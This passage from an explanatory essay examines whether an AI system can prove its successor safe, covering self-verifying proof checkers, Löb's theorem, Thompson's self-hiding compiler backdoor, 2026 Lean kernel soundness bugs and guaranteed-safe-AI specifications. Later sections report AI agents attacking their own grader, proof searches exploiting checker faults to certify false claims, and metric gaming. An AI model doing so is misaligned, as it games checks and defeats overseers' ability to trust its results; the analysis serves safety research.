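- HOL with one extra axiom proves that HOL is consistent.

HOL starts with two basic types, truth values and "individuals", and builds further types from the functions between them. The axiom of infinity is that there are infinitely many individuals. Without it, a model can have a single individual, and then every type is finite. There are 2 truth values, 4 functions from truth values to truth values, 16 functions from those 4 functions to truth values, and so on. All these types fit inside one infinite set, and HOL with the axiom of infinity can prove that such a set exists.

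With the axiom of infinity, there are at least as many individuals as natural numbers, and the types built from them keep getting larger. A model needs a universe large enough to hold all of these types, and HOL can't prove that such a universe exists. Harrison's extra axiom supplies one. It is easy to prove in ordinary set theory, so few mathematicians would object to it. But both results follow the pattern of the descending chain, in which an agent can approve only a theory weaker than its own.

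Harrison thinks the results are still worth having. Nearly all the coding errors people had found in such kernels involved renaming variables. These errors caused contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity, so a correctness proof for the weaker logic would expose them.

He also considers whether a bug in HOL Light could allow a false proof of its own correctness. He thinks it unlikely that a bug unnoticed everywhere else would affect only this proof. Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant with a similar logic but quite different code, can also recheck HOL Light's proofs.

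### More verified code, and the same assumption

Harrison left out the rules for introducing definitions, and his description simplified some of the code. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added those rules and produced a working kernel in CakeML, a language with a verified compiler. They did the proofs in HOL4, another proof assistant for HOL.

Kumar and colleagues proved the theorem about the code one function at a time. For example, one function takes a formula p and returns the theorem "p follows from p". It first checks that p is the kind of expression that can be true or false, and reports an error if p is, say, a number. They proved that HOL's rules allow any theorem this function returns. They did the same for every other function in the kernel, and an automatic tool then translated the functions into CakeML and proved that the translation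 was faithful.

They also proved that every formula the rules derive is true in every model of the axioms. Unlike the similar-sounding second theorem, this result would hold even if the axioms had no model, because there would then be no model in which a derived formula could be false. Kumar and colleagues therefore answer the objection from Gödel's theorem by saying that the theorem applies only to proofs of consistency. Logic textbooks routinely prove, without paradox, that the rules of first-order logic are sound in this sense.

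To show that a model exists, Kumar and colleagues needed a universe of sets. For HOL without the axiom of infinity, they could build one out of the natural numbers. The number n counts as a member of m if digit n of m's binary form is 1, counting from the right and starting at 0. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so its members are 0 and 2. These "sets" obey the usual axioms of set theory, except that none is infinite. For full HOL, they had to assume that a suitable universe with an infinite set exists.

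In *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach (2020) extended the formalisation, nicknamed Candle, to the logic of Isabelle/HOL, where one symbol can have separate definitions for different types. They found two fixable mistakes in the handwritten consistency proof they started from. They remark that such self-verification "must always come with an asterisk", which in their case is again the assumption that a universe with an infinite set exists.

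Between 2006 and 2020, these projects verified more and more of the logic and the code, but none of them could drop the assumption. Knowing the program in more detail doesn't help, because the assumption is about sets.

### Milawa replaces its own checker

Milawa is a proof assistant with a simpler logic and a kernel of 1,700 lines of Lisp. In *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover is Sound*, Davis and Myreen used HOL4 to prove that the logic is sound and that the kernel implements it. They combined these proofs with a verified Lisp system that runs on ordinary processors. Their final theorem is that every statement Milawa accepts as proved, when running on that system, is true.

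The HOL proof that Milawa is sound needed no extra assumption about sets because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, Milawa's logic is weaker than HOL. HOL can therefore prove that Milawa's logic has a model. The soundness proof is complete down to the machine code, but Milawa could not have produced it in its own logic.

Milawa does prove something about itself, however. It can replace its whole proof checker with a new one, given a proof of this for every φ:

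If the new checker can prove φ, then the old checker can prove φ.

For example, a new checker might accept in one step that reordering a long sum doesn't change its value, while the old one required a separate step for each swap. To justify the new checker, Milawa has to prove that the large step can always be expanded into small ones. This statement relates two kinds of proof and makes no claim about whether φ is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent Milawa from proving it.

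Milawa can do this repeatedly, and each checker can be as strong as the one before. It is a working example of a program that approves its own replacements by proof. But the replacements only make proofs shorter, and no later checker can prove a theorem that the first one couldn't.

### Lean in Lean

Lean's logic is stronger than HOL. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a complete checker for Lean, written in Lean. It can check all of Mathlib and takes 20 to 50 per cent longer than the original C++ checker. Carneiro has also been proving the new checker correct in Lean.

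So far Carneiro has verified the main body of the checker, including the central functions that work out an expression's type and decide whether two expressions are equal by definition. He proved that their answers agree with Lean's rules as long as the set of available definitions stays fixed. The proof doesn't yet cover the code for adding definitions, which a kernel needs to be usable. It also leaves out inductive types, such as the natural numbers, which Lean builds from zero and a "next number" operation.

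The proof also relies on conjectures about the rules themselves. One is that every expression has essentially only one type. Carneiro published a proof of this, but one of its lemmas was wrong, though he still believes the conjecture. So even the theorem about code is not fully proved for Lean, although trying to prove it has already exposed a serious bug in the original kernel.

Gödel's theorem also makes it hard to prove that the checker always stops. For logics like Lean's, such a proof tends to need assumptions about as strong as the logic itself, so Carneiro thinks Lean is unlikely to be able to prove that its checking always stops. Some artificial examples would keep Lean's checking procedure running forever. His checker avoids this by counting nested calls and reporting an error after 1,000, which is enough for all of Mathlib. Giving up on a proof doesn't make the checker accept anything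 false.

A finished proof about the code would still leave open whether Lean's rules are sound. The usual assumption for showing that they are involves inaccessible cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is an uncountable size that can't be reached from smaller sets. Any smaller set has fewer subsets than the cardinal, and combining fewer than that many smaller sets always gives another smaller set. If the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, are consistent, they can't prove that such cardinals exist. Carneiro showed in earlier work that Lean is consistent if ZFC stays consistent with any finite number of them added, though Lean has since gained features that his proof didn't cover.

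Consistency isn't enough for a parent that needs true answers. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino imagine a mathematician who sees a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, which is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A consistent theory can prove a false claim of this kind, that further examples will always turn up.

Bresolin and Mamino prove that Lean's logic and ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals have exactly the same theorems about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. A mathematician who accepts those cardinals should therefore believe both the conjecture and Lean's consistency.

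### From "provable" to "true"

People can use any of these results to decide whether to rely on a checker. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, wanted a result that a system could use to verify its own replacement. The replacement will act on future proofs, so the system needs to be able to infer φ from "φ is provable".

Fallenstein worked on this at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's announcement of the result, *New paper* (2015), one reason for the project was that few people had tried to describe a proof assistant inside itself. Fallenstein thought researchers who worked only on the theory might misjudge where the engineering difficulties lay.

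The method uses two copies of HOL. Outer HOL is the logic in which HOL4 proves theorems. Inner HOL is the description of that logic inside HOL4, where formulas are data that a program can take apart. Kumar and colleagues had already proved that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model. Fallenstein and Kumar needed one particular model, in which each inner formula means the same as its outer counterpart. They built it like this:

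1. They assume that some type, μ, is the size of an inaccessible cardinal and larger than the type of individuals. The objects in μ can then serve as a universe of sets.
2. They give each object of outer HOL its own copy in μ. The number 5 gets a copy, and the function that adds 1 becomes a set of pairs.
3. Their software works through a formula from its smallest parts upwards and proves that each inner part refers to the copy of the outer one. For "x + 1", it already knows this about x and about the function that adds 1, so it can prove it for the whole expression.
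4. At the end, the software has proved that the inner formula is true in the model exactly when the outer formula is true.

If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in this model, and so φ itself is true. The software produces the following theorem for any formula φ that doesn't mention μ:

If μ is an inaccessible cardinal larger than the type of individuals, then □φ → φ.

Here □ refers to proofs in ordinary HOL, without the assumption about μ. The theorem also covers false formulas such as 3 × 5 = 12, so it implies that HOL is consistent. HOL can't prove its own consistency, so an extra assumption is essential. This one is stronger than HOL needs and stronger than Harrison's extra axiom, but it concerns inaccessible cardinals, which set theorists know well.

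MIRI reports that the most important unexpected difficulty came from polymorphism, which lets one HOL symbol apply to many types. For example, the equals sign can compare numbers, lists or functions. The software has to tag every copy with the type it came from, or it could confuse two objects of different types.

### A system that can change how it accepts updates

Fallenstein and Kumar illustrate this theorem with an operating system that can install new versions of itself but must never overwrite a certain file. Its designers could require a proof that each new version is safe until the next replacement, and check that the code for accepting updates hasn't changed. This is again a fixed checker, so the designers have to establish its soundness only once.

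The problem becomes harder if a new version may change how it accepts updates. The proof about that version must then cover every later version its code might accept, so the argument from "proved safe" to "safe" must work again at each replacement. But □ refers to proofs that don't assume an inaccessible cardinal. For those proofs to use one, outer HOL must assume two, and in general n cardinals inside require n + 1 outside. The number of assumed cardinals therefore falls with each replacement, which recreates the descending chain with cardinals in place of theories.

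Fallenstein and Kumar solve this with a technique called model polymorphism, which counts cardinals and updates together. Let C(t) mean that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before and all larger than the type of individuals. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it lets in, behave safely for t updates. The system then follows this rule:

Install v only if HOL proves that, for every t, C(t) → Safe(t, v).

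Their software proves a matching form of reflection. If v passes this test, then for every t:

C(t + 1) → Safe(t, v)

The conclusion needs one more cardinal than the proof about v did. Now suppose the designers have checked that the first version, v₀, behaves safely apart from its updates. They can reason like this:

1. Assume C(t + 1).
2. Any version v that v₀ installs has passed the test, so Safe(t, v) holds.
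3. One update leads from v₀ to v, and v is safe for t more. Therefore Safe(t + 1, v₀) holds.

So HOL proves C(t) → Safe(t, v₀) for every t, as the test requires. The first version would accept a copy of itself, and later versions can use the same argument about their own replacements. A guarantee for three updates uses three cardinals. After one update, two updates remain, so two cardinals are enough. Each update lowers the number of cardinals needed by one, much like the countdown in Fallenstein's theory Tκ.

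To conclude that v₀ is safe for any number of updates, the designers must accept C(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that a much stronger assumption, that a Mahlo cardinal exists, would justify all of these at once, and they describe it as not uncommon in set theory. A Mahlo cardinal is inaccessible, and the number of inaccessible cardinals below it equals its own size.

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the reflection theorems but not a system that replaces itself. In its announcement, MIRI gives toy agents that reason this way as the next goal. Fallenstein and Kumar also suggest a more flexible version of Milawa for HOL. Milawa requires proof that a new checker accepts no new theorems, but this version would require proof that everything the new checker accepts is true. It could therefore adopt some stronger rules.

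### Whether one assumption solves the problem

A parent that accepts these cardinals can approve a successor that reasons in the same logic and follows the same rule, without knowing what the successor will do. Löb's theorem seemed to rule this out. Later generations need no new assumptions, since the millionth version depends on the same cardinals as the first.

This matters because Fallenstein worries that small risks add up over many rewrites. The assumption about cardinals may be false, but the chance of that is the same whether the system replaces itself ten times or a billion times.

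Every proof also starts from unproved axioms, and a parent that refused to assume any could hardly do mathematics. These axioms are less exotic than they look. By Bresolin and Mamino's theorem, anyone who believes whatever Lean can prove about numbers already accepts everything that infinitely many inaccessible cardinals imply about numbers.

The objection is that the parent has proved only that v₀ is safe for t updates *if* there are t inaccessible cardinals, and it can't remove the condition. The designers have to supply the belief that these cardinals exist, just as they supplied the confidence in PA. If the parent adopts the cardinals as axioms, it can't prove that the enlarged theory is sound, so the original question arises again for that theory.

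Reading the successor's code won't help either, because no program contains evidence about inaccessible cardinals. Assuming that they exist also seems far stronger than the problem requires. The parent needs to establish that proofs about a finite machine are reliable, and it could assume that directly by adding the soundness schema for HOL to its axioms. But mathematicians have studied the cardinals for other reasons, so the designers have some evidence for assuming them beyond wanting to trust HOL.

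The objection is right that the assumption stays unproved, but it would be a mistake to treat all unproved assumptions as equally bad.

It is much better to rely on one fixed assumption that people can examine before the first version runs than on a chain of theories that get weaker with every generation. For successors that keep the same logic, this seems to be the best answer Gödel's theorem allows.

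It is less satisfactory for a parent that hopes its successors will find better axioms. Suppose a later version has good reasons to believe that a Mahlo cardinal exists and wants to act on proofs that use one. To pass the test, it needs a proof in HOL, assuming t inaccessible cardinals, that acting on those proofs is safe. No finite number of inaccessible cardinals is enough to prove the stronger theory sound, so the system would have to reject this version even if its new axiom is true.

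## Whether the checker, the compiler and the machine can be relied on

Even if a parent accepts the axioms of its logic, it has only proved something about source code. The successor runs as machine code, on a processor and under an operating system, and the parent relied on another program to check the proof. If any of these is faulty, the proof could look correct and the successor could still write 3 and 5.

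Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, argue that a safety proof moves the risk instead of removing it. Trusting the axioms deals only with the risk that they are inconsistent. The checker may still accept something that isn't a proof, the definition of safety may be wrong, or the deployed system may differ from the one the proof describes.

### A compiler that hides its own corruption

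Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an attack on compilers in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). It has three stages:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that it recognises the Unix login program. The compiler then produces a version of that program that accepts a password known to the attacker, as well as the user's own.
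2. Anyone who reads the compiler's source would notice this, so the attacker adds a second change. The compiler now also recognises its own source code, and inserts both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself.
3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the result, and deletes both changes from the source.

From then on, the source code of both programs is clean, but compiling it produces a corrupt compiler and a corrupt login program.

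The attack works because a compiler can contain information that its source code doesn't. Thompson gives a harmless example. C programmers write \v for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. Someone has to write that number into the compiler's source once and compile it. After that, the source can define \v as \v, with no 11 anywhere in it, because each version of the compiler gets the number from the version that compiled it.

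Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, who never detected it. He concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from code they have no reason to trust. He added that he could have used an assembler, a loader or processor microcode instead of a compiler, and that the attack gets harder to detect at each lower level.

A parent that relies on readable code could therefore prove the right theorem about every line of its successor, read the compiler's source as well, and still switch on a successor with a different goal. A proof about the machine code, like CakeML's, would rule this out, but the parent would then have to trust the program that checked the proof.

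### Compiling the compiler twice

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2005) describes a way to detect the attack without proving anything about the compiler. Henry Spencer had posted the idea in 1998. Let A be the suspect compiler, in machine code, and S the source code it supposedly came from. The method also needs a second compiler, T, preferably from an unrelated supplier.

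| Step | Action | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compile S with A | A again, bit for bit |
| 2 | Compile S with T | B, which does the same job as A in different machine code |
| 3 | Compile S with B | C |
| 4 | Compare C with A | No difference |

The first step confirms only that the compiler can reproduce itself. A corrupt compiler also passes, because the attack persists by having the compiler copy the corruption into each new version of itself.

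The later steps can expose the attack. T generates different instructions from A, so B and A don't match byte for byte. But if A is a faithful translation of S, as B is, the two should give the same output for the same input. When they both compile S, A reproduces itself and B produces C, so C must equal A. If A contains Thompson's changes, B doesn't, because T wasn't written to insert them. C then lacks them too and differs from A.

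The method assumes that T translates S correctly and that the compiler S describes always produces the same output from the same input, so it can't add the date, for example. T may be slow or even malicious, as long as this doesn't affect the result of compiling S. To defeat the comparison, an attacker would therefore also have to corrupt T so that it inserts matching changes when it compiles S.

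A match shows only that A corresponds to S. If somebody put a malicious instruction in S, visible to any reader, it would appear in both A and C, and the two would still match. Wheeler's method therefore doesn't replace reading the source or proving theorems about it, but it makes both worthwhile again, because a match means that conclusions about S also apply to A.

Wheeler later gave a formal proof in his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). When he announced it on a security mailing list, Gadi Evron objected that the chain of trust continues above and below the compiler until people take something on faith. Wheeler answered that "compiler" can be defined to include other components. The comparison could then cover the operating system too, but the tester would need a second one.

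Second compilers are getting easier to produce, since Claude wrote one and proved it correct in about a month. But if people suspect an AI parent of corrupting its compiler, a second compiler written by the same parent would help them little.

### False proofs that passed

Proof checkers have had faults, and in 2026 AI systems became good at finding them. A contradiction implies every statement, so if a checker accepts a proof of a falsehood such as 0 = 1, it can be made to accept a proof of any claim, including the claim that a successor is safe.

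In March, Claude Opus 4.6, with expert help, found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq, the proof assistant Leroy used for CompCert, and none in Lean's official kernel. Carneiro attributes Rocq's earlier faults to the many interacting features in its kernel. Lean's designers chose a simpler kernel partly to avoid such faults.

Finding nothing in March turned out to be weak evidence. As Kang and Kim point out, "this kernel accepts only valid proofs" is a claim about every possible input, so failed attacks cannot establish it, however many there are, while accepting one false proof would refute it. On 22 July, Lean's developers repaired a kernel fault that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes (2026). Exploiting the fault required a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in cruder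 ways.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, Rust.

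In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains that Kumar's false proof exploited two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel skipped a check on one part of certain complicated definitions. Nanoda performed that check but left out a different one elsewhere in its code.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a falsehood and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. De Moura stresses that Lean's rules never allowed the bad step and that the kernel failed to enforce them.

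Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggests that models able to find such bugs had only just become available, which would explain why both were found at about the same time.

### What the other checkers caught

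De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed a separate bug in each program, but that people must keep all their checkers up to date. A Lean presentation from June 2026 gives another reason for using several checkers. When two independent kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug, and running only one kernel would not have exposed it.

More repairs followed in August. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 list at least three other soundness bugs, and the notes for version 4.33.1 describe the following four faults. OpenAI researchers found at least the first two using the company's internal models.

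| Fault | What happened with other checkers |
|---|---|
| Whether the kernel treated two expressions as equal could depend on which questions it had answered earlier | Nanoda rejected the false proofs |
| The kernel could fail to recognise that something was a proof, and so let data be extracted from it, which Lean's rules forbid | Nanoda accepted the false proof too, but lean4lean probably would not have |
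| A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory | Checkers that don't use the runtime were unaffected |
| Old versions of GMP, a library for calculating with large numbers, could give wrong answers | Checkers that don't use GMP would catch the error |

According to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0, the first three require deliberately constructed input. Mathematicians who write their own proofs are unlikely to produce such input by accident. The risk is greater for people who check proofs from a source they don't trust, and it may also be greater for a parent that searches for certificates automatically.

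A second checker helps only if it doesn't make all the same mistakes as the first. If two checkers each miss one false proof in 100, one in 10,000 will pass both when their mistakes are unrelated, but one in 100 will when their mistakes are identical. In the Collatz case, Carneiro's lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because he had adapted that part of his program from the official one. His proof of lean4lean's correctness did not yet cover that part, and de Moura expects that completing the proof would have exposed the bug.

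Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers are worthwhile. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on his blog Machine Logic, he writes that he knows of no case in which one detected a soundness error that a kernel had missed. Storing complete proofs so that other programs can recheck them also takes a lot of memory. Paulson prefers an older design, in which the programming language ensures that only a few trusted functions can create a theorem, so nobody has to store the proof. He also thinks that Lean's kernel does too much.

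Paulson wrote this on 30 July, before the August repairs. Nanoda's rejection of some of the later false proofs counts only partly against his view, because people found that fault by attacking the official kernel, not by noticing a disagreement between checkers. More important for a parent, the second checker would have rejected a false certificate of this kind. One can follow Paulson's advice to keep kernels small and still use several.

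### Faults underneath verified code

A proof about a program also depends on the runtime, the software that manages memory and performs other basic services while the program runs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes a test of lean-zip, a file compression program. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip in Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original.

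For the test, the blog's author removed the proofs and documentation, so that Claude would not give up on finding bugs in code it knew to be verified. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of damaged or unusual files, for about 19 hours. After more than 105 million runs, it had found no memory faults in the verified code, but two problems outside it:

- **A fault in the runtime.** When a program asked for an extremely large array, Lean's runtime could miscalculate the space required and set aside far too little. The program could then write past the end of it. The fault was in every version of Lean up to that time.
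- **A missing specification.** The part of lean-zip that opens archives believed whatever size a file claimed to have. A tiny file that claimed to be enormous could make the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had stated or proved a theorem about this part.

CompCert's testers had also found bugs in the unverified parts and none in the verified ones. The lean-zip result is good evidence for verification, but the runtime fault is worrying because every Lean program that uses such arrays depends on the faulty code. The counter that overflowed in August was also in the runtime, and in that case the fault led to a false proof.

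*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, reports another fault outside the kernel. Lean showed a few nonsensical lines as a correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of a bug in a low-level function that extracts parts of a text. The company's researchers came across the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

### Kernels with proofs of their own

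Lean's developers have responded by verifying the checkers. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), version 4.35.0 includes four additional kernels, and one command checks a proof with all of them. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory instead of giving a wrong answer.

Two of the additional kernels, con-leche and con-ron, come with proofs. Claude wrote con-leche in Lean, under Breitner's close supervision, and proved that every collection of definitions and theorems it accepts has a model in set theory. Since 0 = 1 is false in every model, con-leche can't accept a proof of it unless something outside its code goes wrong. This guarantee doesn't appear to slow it down, since con-leche executes about 30 per cent fewer instructions on Mathlib than the official kernel.

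Con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, and proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. For a fault beneath the two programs to let a false proof through both, Lean's compiler or runtime and Rust's would now have to go wrong in the same way. Wheeler's method also relies on a similar coincidence being unlikely, but it compares compiled programs, while Breitner's compares the checkers' verdicts on proofs.

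The official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have caused it to accept an invalid proof. Harrison had the same worry about HOL Light. Other kernels can recheck the proof, which makes such an error less likely.

People used this redundancy to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same exported proof. Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did con-leche, con-ron and several checkers from other developers. It is very unlikely that so many different programs would all be wrong about the same proof. Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs them on the same tests. The Arena's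 page on the official kernel shows that version 4.35.0 gave the right answer on all 247 tests that have one.

### Why agreement doesn't answer Löb

Extra checkers make it more likely that an accepted proof follows from the axioms, but they can't supply the soundness schema. All 36 checkers in the Arena are meant to enforce Lean's rules, so if those rules allowed a proof of a false statement, even perfect checkers would accept it.

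The fault in the Collatz case was in a program, not in the theory. One person found it, another repaired it within an hour of the report, and anyone could then test the repair. Löb's theorem, by contrast, is a result in logic, so no future version of Lean can remove it.

Under Con-leche's theorem, whatever the program accepts has a model, but the proof relies on assuming that a particular set theory is consistent. Earlier self-verification projects needed the same sort of assumption, and the new proof doesn't weaken it.

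For anyone using proof checkers today, the engineering faults are a more pressing problem than Löb's theorem. The bugs of 2026 let real programs accept false certificates, whereas the theorem gives no reason to think that any particular certificate is wrong. The theorem matters when a parent has to approve, in advance, everything its successor will ever prove.

### What a hard search will find

A parent that looks for a certificate generates candidates until the checker accepts one. The accepted candidate may be a valid proof or an invalid one that exploits a fault. The harder it is to find a valid proof, the more likely the accepted one is to be invalid.

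Suppose that one attempt in 10 million happens to exploit a fault in the checker. The results then depend on the claim that the parent is trying to prove:

| Claim about the successor | Chance of a valid proof per attempt | Share of accepted proofs that are false |
|---|---|---|
| True and easy to prove | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| True and hard to prove | 1 in 10 million | Half |
| False | None | All |

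If the claim is false, 10 million independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one accepted "proof", and 100 million are almost certain to. The Collatz disproof fits the last row if the conjecture is true, as most mathematicians expect. Any disproof would then be invalid, and the checker could accept it only because of a fault.

The parent can exploit a fault without intending to, if it keeps trying proofs and saves whatever passes. The problem gets worse if it also learns from its successes, because a fault that yields a contradiction can be used to prove anything. Once the parent found such a fault, it could use it to certify every later successor with much less effort than a valid proof would take.

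*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports a flaw that could let unfinished proofs count as successes. Lean lets programmers put a placeholder where a proof is missing and normally warns about it, but under certain conditions the warning did not appear. The researchers audited one model's proofs and had to discard 4 solutions found with up to 32 attempts per problem, and 8 found with up to 128. They found no such proofs from two other models. The numbers are small, and the fault was in the warning rather than the kernel, but a longer search did find more false successes.

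Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to, and he describes the apparent counterexamples as publicity stunts. This is reassuring about current theorem provers, but less so about agents in general. Kang and Kim note that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had first attacked their own grader, which plays the same role in an evaluation as a checker does in a proof.

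Adding more checkers to the search helps less than it seems to. If the parent can try each candidate on every checker, it is searching for one that passes them all, and the Collatz disproof shows that unrelated bugs can be combined. It would be safer to keep one checker out of the search and run it only on the finished certificate. If that checker rejects the certificate, the parent should treat the rejection as a sign that something is wrong, rather than keep searching for a certificate it accepts.

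## Whether alignment can be written as a specification

If the parent has a valid certificate, a checker with no faults and a machine that runs the code correctly, it has proved one stated property of its successor. If that property is "never writes outside its own memory", the successor may still have any goal. To trust the goal, the parent needs a theorem about it, and somebody has to state that theorem before it can be proved.

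The online essay *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* explains that a specification, in the technical sense, is a formula in a logic fixed beforehand. The formula has to exclude every successor with a wrong goal and allow at least one that does useful work, but it doesn't have to describe everything good about a successor.

### From arithmetic to people

For the registers, the formula is short. If x and y are the final values, the successor must make this true:

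(x + y = 8 and x × y = 12) or (x = 0 and y = 0)

The second half allows it to do nothing. Anyone who knows how the 20 dollars are earned can compare the formula with the task in a few seconds. Tegmark described a similar case in a talk. A neural network had learned to add, an automatic tool translated its method into Python, and a proof in Dafny showed that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. The proof was possible because everyone already agrees on what correct addition is.

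A compiler's specification is longer. Leroy's theorem fits on one line, but the word "behaves" in it depends on long formal descriptions of C and the processor, which can contain mistakes, as CompCert's testers found. Still, Leroy could start from a language standard and a processor manual, and he never had to state what any program was for.

Safe action among people is even harder to specify. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a household robot that must clean, fetch things and make sure no harm comes to anyone. Suppose the successor is the program controlling this robot, and the robot is about to hand someone a cup of tea. Whether this harms them depends on how hot the tea is, how steady their hands are and whether they can swallow safely. The formula has to define harm, and because none of these facts is in the code, it also has to refer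 to a model of the room and the person.

| Property | What the formula is about | Where the definitions come from |
|---|---|---|
| The registers hold an acceptable pair | Two numbers | Arithmetic |
| The compiled program behaves as the source does | Two programs | A language standard and a processor manual |
| The successor harms nobody | A program, its surroundings and the people in them | No agreed text exists |

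### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, and his 16 co-authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They call their programme guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of what would happen in response to anything the AI system might do.
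- **Safety specification:** a formula that separates acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones.
- **Verifier:** a program that produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability that the system violates the specification in the world model.

The AI system can be an unreadable network, because the verifier can check its outputs one at a time, much as Necula and Lee's kernel checked programs from strangers. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give enough assurance for the most powerful systems. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent.

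"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 3, people write formulas for limited properties that are fairly easy to state. Level 4 uses logic for the overall formula but uses neural networks to classify things, such as what counts as a person. At level 7, the formula "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". If a parent system proved that its successor's fully readable code satisfied a level 4 formula, it would still depend on the unreadable weights of the neural networks in the specification.

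The model must also describe people, and an accurate model of a person would itself be a general AI system. To avoid building one, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things people might do and requiring the successor to be safe whichever they choose. A self-driving car would then have to be safe whether a pedestrian waits or crosses. Somebody still has to choose the range. If it includes every movement a human body can make, a pedestrian might leap in front of the car at any moment, and the car could meet the requirement only by staying parked.

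A world model may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. Suppose the verifier proves that the successor satisfies the specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. In the real world, the successor then satisfies the specification with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 1,000, the guarantee is about 90 per cent for 100 steps, 37 per cent for 1,000 steps and 0.005 per cent for 10,000. A 99 per cent guarantee for a million steps would require an ε of about one in 100 million. The real chance of safety may be much higher, since a wrong prediction doesn't always lead to harm. But no proof gives the value of ε, which has to be estimated by observing how well the model predicts.

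One remedy is to approve the successor for a short period and then verify it again. Another is to monitor it as it runs and switch to a simpler backup if the world stops matching the model. The US standards agency NIST (2026) also recommends continuously monitoring and updating AI systems to keep them secure, based on a proof that uses Gödel's logic.

### Trying to define harm

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the specification is hard to write, and give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on almost any fact about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The alternative is to forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from a trained network.

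Readable code would help with this second version. If the successor keeps its estimates in a labelled table, the parent can prove that the successor never gives advice when the risk of injury listed there is above one in a million. But that theorem would be about the successor's estimates, which may be wrong. The parent had the same problem with the registers, where it could prove that the successor had a proof but not that the numbers were right.

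Designers often replace a vague word with something they can measure. For example, they might tell a hospital system to keep the number of recorded injuries low. This works while nobody is trying hard to lower the number, but a capable system might find that the easiest way to lower it is to make injuries harder to report. This tendency is called Goodhart's law, and because of it, a successor that plans better needs a more accurate specification.

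The definition could also come from data about what people choose. But even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data fit many different sets of preferences. Somebody who takes the train every day may love trains, hate driving or be saving money, and a successor that guesses the wrong reason will misjudge what else they want. The learned preferences are also usually stored in a network that nobody can read. A related proposal treats the person and the AI system as partners in a game where both receive the same reward but only the person knows what earns it, so the system has a reason to ask questions and accept correction. A parent could try to prove that its successor plays this game well, given a model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want.

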